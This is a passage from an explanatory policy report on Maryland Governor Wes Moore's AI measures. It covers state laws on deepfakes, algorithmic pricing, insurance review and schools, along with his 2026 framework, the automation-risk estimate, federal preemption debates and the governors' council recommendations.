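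SB 8 also punishes the same conduct much more severely when it involves AI. Someone who assumes another person's identity to harass them faces at most a year in prison and a $500 fine. If they do it with a deepfake, with fraudulent intent, and cause serious distress, they face up to five years and $10,000. Ordinary identity fraud usually becomes a felony only when at least $1,500 is at stake, whereas the AI offense has no minimum. A tenant who used an image generator to fake a pay stub could therefore be committing a felony. Legislators may have wanted to deter large-scale scams, but the statute distinguishes them from small ones only by the number of victims.

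Earlier bills failed in the General Assembly and never reached Moore. UMBC lists a 2024 bill on sexual deepfakes that passed the House 139 to 0 but failed in the Senate, and two 2025 bills, on election deepfakes and AI identity fraud, that stalled. The 2025 bills were forerunners of SB 141 and SB 8.

### Prices, health insurance and schools

Moore signed House Bill 895 on 28 April 2026. It bars food retailers and delivery services from using AI and personal data to set individual prices for customers, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Maryland AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). For example, a supermarket may not charge one shopper more for milk because an algorithm predicts that she will pay it, though it could apparently still use AI to raise the price for everyone. ungovr's *Maryland*, a summary of state AI laws, calls the ban the first of its kind in the country. Maryland has no general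 requirement for chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to the same summary.

House Bill 820 (Chapter 747), a 2025 health insurance law, regulates how insurers use AI in utilization review, which determines whether a treatment is medically necessary. According to the State of Maryland's *Legislation*, insurers may not use AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care, and a qualified health care provider must take part in any final decision against the patient. The software must rely on the patient's medical history rather than on group data alone.

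Human review can become a formality at insurers, as it can among the state's own caseworkers. But HB 820 also requires insurers to track every quarter whether AI was involved in decisions against patients, and the Maryland Insurance Commissioner can audit the tools. The commissioner could use these records to check whether denials rise after an insurer adopts a new system. This makes HB 820 easier to enforce than the privacy law's opt-out, which depends on residents knowing that a company has profiled them.

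Senate Bill 720 of 2026 requires the State Department of Education to write AI guidance and each local school system to appoint an AI coordinator. School systems had 120 days from the guidance to adopt their own policies, and most deadlines fell in September 2026, according to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026). The libertarian magazine Reason's *5 Bills Signed by Wes Moore That Will Impact Housing and AI* (2026) argued that the new housing and AI laws, however well intended, would add red tape.

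The General Assembly had also planned to get expert advice on regulating private companies. House Bill 956 of 2025 (Chapter 105) created a workgroup to study consumer protection, AI's effects on workers, and what powers the Attorney General needs to police AI. The workgroup did not meet in its first year because the Senate president and the House speaker had not appointed anyone to lead it, according to the University of Maryland Center for Cyber, Health, and Hazard Strategies' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Implementation Workgroup Annual Report* (2026). Ten seats for legislators were also empty. The staff drafted bylaws and built a database of AI bills in all 50 states, but the workgroup made no recommendations. The legislature's leaders, rather than Moore, seem responsible for this failure.

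### The 2026 framework

Moore published the 2026 framework on 22 September, six weeks before the election. *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (Office of Governor Wes Moore, 2026) presented it as a response to the lack of federal guardrails. In a statement quoted in *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate* (Wood, 2026), Moore said residents "deserve guardrails that safeguard their rights, privacy, and dignity".

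The first of the framework's three principles is that Marylanders deserve protection from new threats to their rights and safety, and to the state's infrastructure, democracy, public services and economy. The Office of Governor Wes Moore is particularly concerned about deepfakes and bias. It also warns that AI can deny people care, discriminate "behind a veneer of neutrality" and take away people's control of their data and likeness. Maryland already has three deepfake laws, so bias is the bigger gap in its protections. Legislators have proposed requiring companies to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, housing and credit, and to disclose when they use it, but the state has no general law of this kind.

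The framework's second principle is that workers and their unions deserve a voice in how AI affects them, high-quality training and "real transition support". The state's AFL-CIO had asked legislators for something similar in February, although a "voice" could mean anything from a survey to a right to negotiate. The framework also lists covert surveillance and deskilling (when a job comes to require less skill) as harms to workers, and the privacy law gives employees almost no protection from either.

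The third principle is that children must be protected from exploitation and harm, including from unsafe platforms and chatbots. The General Assembly had just considered bills on this subject without passing them. Chambers reports that a 2026 bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, passed its committee but never got a floor vote. A bill on AI-enabled toys did not get out of committee.

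Moore can carry out parts of the framework himself. He could have DoIT require agencies to consult unions before they adopt AI, and he can propose money for training in the state budget. His administration had already announced $4 million for workforce programs tied to AI and other emerging technologies, WBFF reported. But new rules on chatbots, biased lending software or private employers' monitoring of staff would need legislation, which the General Assembly could take up when it convenes in January 2027. Even then, federal labor law limits how far a state can regulate bargaining between private employers and unions.

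The principles and the harms listed with them are about everyday uses of AI, such as a biased hiring tool, a fake video or a chatbot that harms a child. They don't mention the most capable models or their developers, and they don't call for safety testing before release or reports of serious incidents. "Threats to infrastructure" could cover a cyberattack by an advanced AI system, but the framework emphasizes how people and organizations use AI. That is a reasonable priority for a governor whose existing powers and agencies mostly concern schools, benefits, insurance and work. But a law based on these principles alone would place few duties on the developers of the most powerful systems.

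### The data center order

The day after he published the framework, Moore signed an executive order on data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. The order creates a standard review process, a task force and a public dashboard (CBS News, *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*). Moore also said he would work with the General Assembly to repeal a 2020 sales and use tax exemption for data centers (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). He had previously wanted to "supercharge" the industry, and Willis and Wintrode (2026) described him as caught between organized labor, which supports the construction, and environmentalists and community groups, who want tighter regulation (*Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now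 he’s changing course*). The order may not satisfy the strongest opponents because it includes no pause or ban (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). A review process can improve or delay individual projects, but it does not limit how many data centers Maryland will have.

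## Moore on AI risk, jobs and federal preemption

Moore has become more openly worried about AI since 2024. When he announced his AI executive order in January 2024, he talked about AI mainly as a way to modernize government. In his February 2026 State of the State address, his three priorities were supporting workers, using AI to improve public services, and ensuring that Maryland benefits from economic growth from AI, according to WBFF (2026).

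On 4 September 2026, a WBFF reporter asked Moore about public anxiety over AI. "I think there is a reason for people to be concerned," he said. He argued that the public had not received "real proper communication" about the technology, but praised its potential in public safety, education and health care.

Moore was more critical in an Associated Press interview on 1 October, which ABC News published. President Donald Trump had met AI executives at the White House that week and signed a voluntary accord with them that includes internal and external reviews. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". Moore called the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and asked who in the room had argued for more transparency or regulation. He said the White House and Congress should lead on AI, but that if they don't, governors "cannot just sit on our hands".

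These remarks are about jobs, the public's trust and who should make the rules. The Associated Press report attributes a warning about an existential threat to humanity to technology executives, and does not quote Moore on the subject. He came closer on 22 November, when he said governors agree that "humans must stay in control". That could mean people must be able to stop an advanced AI system, or only that a caseworker should make the final decision about someone's benefits. Moore did not specify, and went on to talk about protecting workers, consumers and children.

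Some AI researchers think this emphasis is wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, told WBFF that leaders "should be much more concerned about whether humanity will survive it". He also called mass unemployment a threat to society, which is much closer to Moore's concerns.

### Jobs and the 39.6% estimate

The Innovation Team in Moore's administration estimated that 39.6% of Maryland's workforce is in occupations at high risk of automation by AI, WBFF reported. That was the highest share of any state in the team's analysis. Maryland has roughly 3 million workers, so the estimate covers more than a million people.

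The team took 2023 federal data on occupations and used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to rate whether AI could perform each task in those jobs. Maryland may rank first because so many of its residents do office and professional work, which is largely reading, writing and analysis.

The 39.6% estimate is the share of jobs in occupations rated as high-risk, not a forecast of job losses. The ratings measure whether AI can do an occupation's tasks, but employers also consider cost, legal liability and whether customers want to deal with a person. The estimate includes everyone in a high-risk occupation, even a bookkeeper whose firm has no plans to use AI. The ratings also come from language models and may be wrong about what a job involves in practice, which could make the estimate too high or too low. It could also become too low as AI systems keep learning to do new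 tasks.

The team says its findings do not represent the administration's position, so it would be wrong to call the figure Moore's forecast. The figure is still a reason to ask what the state would do if even a small part of that risk became real.

So far, the state has mainly offered training. Besides the $4 million for workforce programs, Maryland awarded $1.23 million in July 2026 to organizations that expect to train nearly 600 people in life sciences, technology, aerospace, defense and manufacturing. That is about $2,000 per person and fewer than one trainee for every thousand workers in the high-risk occupations. The program is aimed at selected industries rather than at people who have lost jobs to AI.

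When a WBFF reporter asked Moore what the plan was, he talked about guardrails, community involvement and the need for governors to help shape AI policy. WBFF noted that he did not give a framework for protecting displaced workers, a level of job losses that would prompt the state to step in, or a goal for limiting those losses. His office did not answer two written follow-up questions. One asked whether he could guarantee that Maryland's push into AI would not cost residents their jobs, which no governor could honestly promise. The other asked how much public money he would spend to make Maryland an AI hub.

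The 2026 framework, which Moore published later that month, promised workers support through job transitions but did not say what form it would take. More detail may come from the National Governors Association (NGA), the bipartisan body of US governors that Moore chairs. It has a $1 million partnership with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps states prepare workers for AI. According to the NGA's announcement, *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*, the two will look for ways to support people between jobs, tie training to what employers need and give companies incentives to retrain and redeploy staff. They plan to share their findings in February 2027. The findings would give states models to copy, but Maryland would still have to pay for its own version.

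### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and federal agencies can sometimes do so by regulation. A president cannot do so by executive order alone.

In 2025, Congress considered a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The version the House passed would have stopped states from enforcing most rules aimed specifically at AI, with exceptions for general laws that treat AI like other technology and for provisions that carry criminal penalties. Senators later cut the moratorium to five years. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it, CIO Dive reported, and the Senate did so in July by 99 votes to 1.

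Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws were to lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order also directed two of Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

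The order's exemption for states' own purchasing and use of AI applies only to the draft law, which also may not preempt child safety laws or most state rules on data centers. The sections on lawsuits, onerous laws and funding contain no exemption. The federal government could therefore object to Maryland's Governance Act, although it would have a weak case because courts generally let a state choose what it buys when it acts as a customer.

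The main proposal in Congress is narrower than the moratorium. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would override laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to a document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Based on the law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *US Federal*, the bill would not affect general laws or rules for AI systems already in use, including rules for companion chatbots.

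In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it an improvement on the earlier draft but objected that it would preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

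The table below compares how far each measure would probably reach into Maryland law, judging by its wording.

| Maryland rules | 2025 moratorium | December 2025 order | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' own use of AI (2024 order and Governance Act) | Unclear | Exempt from the proposed law, but not from lawsuits or funding conditions | No |
| Privacy law's rules on profiling | Probably | Possibly | Probably not |
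| Deepfake laws | Mostly not, because they are criminal laws | Possibly, on free speech grounds | Probably not |
| Limits on AI in food pricing and health insurance | Probably | Possibly | Probably not |
| A future law on chatbots for children | Probably | Exempt from the proposed law, but not from lawsuits or funding conditions | Probably not |
| Future safety rules for AI developers | Yes | Probably | Yes |

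The June draft would therefore have almost no effect on Maryland's current laws, because the state has not regulated how companies develop AI models. It would mainly stop the General Assembly from doing so for three years. The December order is a bigger threat to Moore's plans. It criticizes a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI models to produce false results. Discrimination by AI is one of the main concerns in Moore's 2026 framework, so a Maryland law based on the framework could well lead to a federal lawsuit.

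Congress had not settled the matter by late November. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Three days later, Obernolte said Congress could still pass a bipartisan AI bill by the end of the year, according to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026).

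### One national standard or fifty

Trump argues in his order for a single standard because fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups that cannot afford many lawyers, and because some state laws affect business far outside the state. He also argues that the United States is racing its adversaries and will lose if regulation slows its companies down. Obernolte and Trahan share the concern about a patchwork of state rules, but they would replace it with federal safety duties rather than as little regulation as possible.

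Many of the replies have come from Trump's own party. In their 2025 letter, the Republican governors supported American dominance in AI but argued that states had already found ways to curb its worst excesses while encouraging growth. In February 2026, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, similarly backed Trump's efforts to promote American AI but not at the expense of state safety laws, and was especially concerned about harm to minors, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026).

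The case for one national standard is strongest for developing AI models. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build one version for Maryland and another for Virginia, and the strictest state could set the rules for the whole country. The case is much weaker for how people use AI. A supermarket chain already charges different prices and collects different taxes in different states, and it could turn off personalized pricing in its Maryland stores without changing the underlying model. An insurer that must keep a doctor involved in Maryland is in a similar position.

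But a national standard helps only if it contains adequate protections. If Congress preempted state laws on developers and passed weak federal rules, nobody would be regulating the most serious risks. LawAI, a legal research organization, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced AI, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

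Both sides may have motives besides principles about states' rights. John Dinan, a political scientist who advises the NGA on federalism, told News From The States that both parties had used such principles opportunistically, depending on who held power in Washington.

### The governors' recommendations

Moore announced in the October interview that he and Mike Braun, Indiana's Republican governor and the NGA's vice chair, were forming a bipartisan group of governors to develop an AI framework. They lead it with Cox and Josh Stein, North Carolina's Democratic governor. The group is called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, which sounds more like Trump's agenda than Moore's, perhaps because the governors wanted Republicans in Congress to listen.

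The council published its principles on 22 November. They are meant to make state rules more consistent and to inform the incoming Congress as it develops "an AI framework consistent with federalism principles", according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

The central proposal is a division of labor. The federal government would deal with national and international risks from the development of AI, while states would keep the power to protect residents and govern how people and organizations use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reported that the council also wants:

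- independent safety reviews of advanced models;
- mandatory reports from developers on serious security breaches and safety incidents;
- safeguards that match credible, evidence-based risks, with regular reviews as the technology changes;
- help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts;
- rules that do not favor large companies or keep small ones out of the market.

The council's proposals on advanced models go further than Moore's own framework. Moore leads the council and has put his name to its work, so he presumably accepts them. But they are a compromise among governors from both parties, and he did not discuss them individually in his statement in the NGA's release. He talked about human control, about protecting workers, consumers and children, and about creating jobs while giving workers a voice in how employers use the technology.

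The NGA's document warns that governors will judge any attempt at preemption against the association's existing principles on federalism, according to Charles. In a joint interview with Bloomberg, Moore and the other three governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards. Stanciuc attributes this position to all four and does not quote Moore separately, so it is unclear from that account whether he would accept something like the June draft, which would preserve nearly all of Maryland's current rules.

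Charles, who writes for the conservative site Townhall, criticized the governors for demanding a role in regulating something they admit they don't understand. All four acknowledged that they do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it, according to a social media post he quoted.

The criticism has some basis in Maryland, where the state made mistakes in the inventory of its own AI systems. A government that makes such mistakes could easily write useless or harmful rules. But the same criticism applies to Congress, and doing nothing is also a decision made without much understanding. Independent reviews and incident reports are a sensible response because they would give officials information they now lack. The criticism is stronger against detailed rules on how companies should build their models, but the governors would leave the risks of AI development to Washington.

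### Moore and other governors

Other governors issued AI orders before Moore, and his was not the most specific. Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-12-23 on 6 September 2023, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed Executive Order 2023-19 two weeks later. Both orders concentrated on generative AI, whereas Moore's covers AI generally. So does Executive Order 30, which Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, signed on 18 January 2024, ten days after Moore's order.

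Newsom's order had the clearest deadlines. It gave agencies 60 days to report on the most promising uses and the risks of generative AI, and until January 2024 to issue guidelines on buying and using the technology. It also told agencies to list their high-risk uses of generative AI, which Maryland did not require until the Governance Act. Shapiro's order is the closest to Moore's in design because it combined a list of core values with a new governing board. Youngkin's order came with standards for state agencies and guidelines for schools, and it called for standards on police use of AI. Moore's order did not cover police use and left agency standards until later.

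Enforcement of all four orders depends mostly on the governor's authority over the officials who work for him. If an agency ignores the order, the governor can overrule or replace its head, but residents have little recourse. In Maryland, the Governance Act partly addressed this weakness four months later.

By September 2026, governors in several states were acting on AI. ABC News reported that California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued orders or took other steps to set standards in the same month as Maryland. It also reported that two Republican governors, Cox in Utah and Greg Abbott in Texas, cracked down on data center development. Moore's contributions were the 2026 framework and the data center order. He has had more influence as chair of the NGA, where he could bring Republicans such as Braun and Cox into a joint position while Congress was deciding how much power to leave to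 the states. AI may also be an issue in the next presidential campaign, though Moore has said he is not running.
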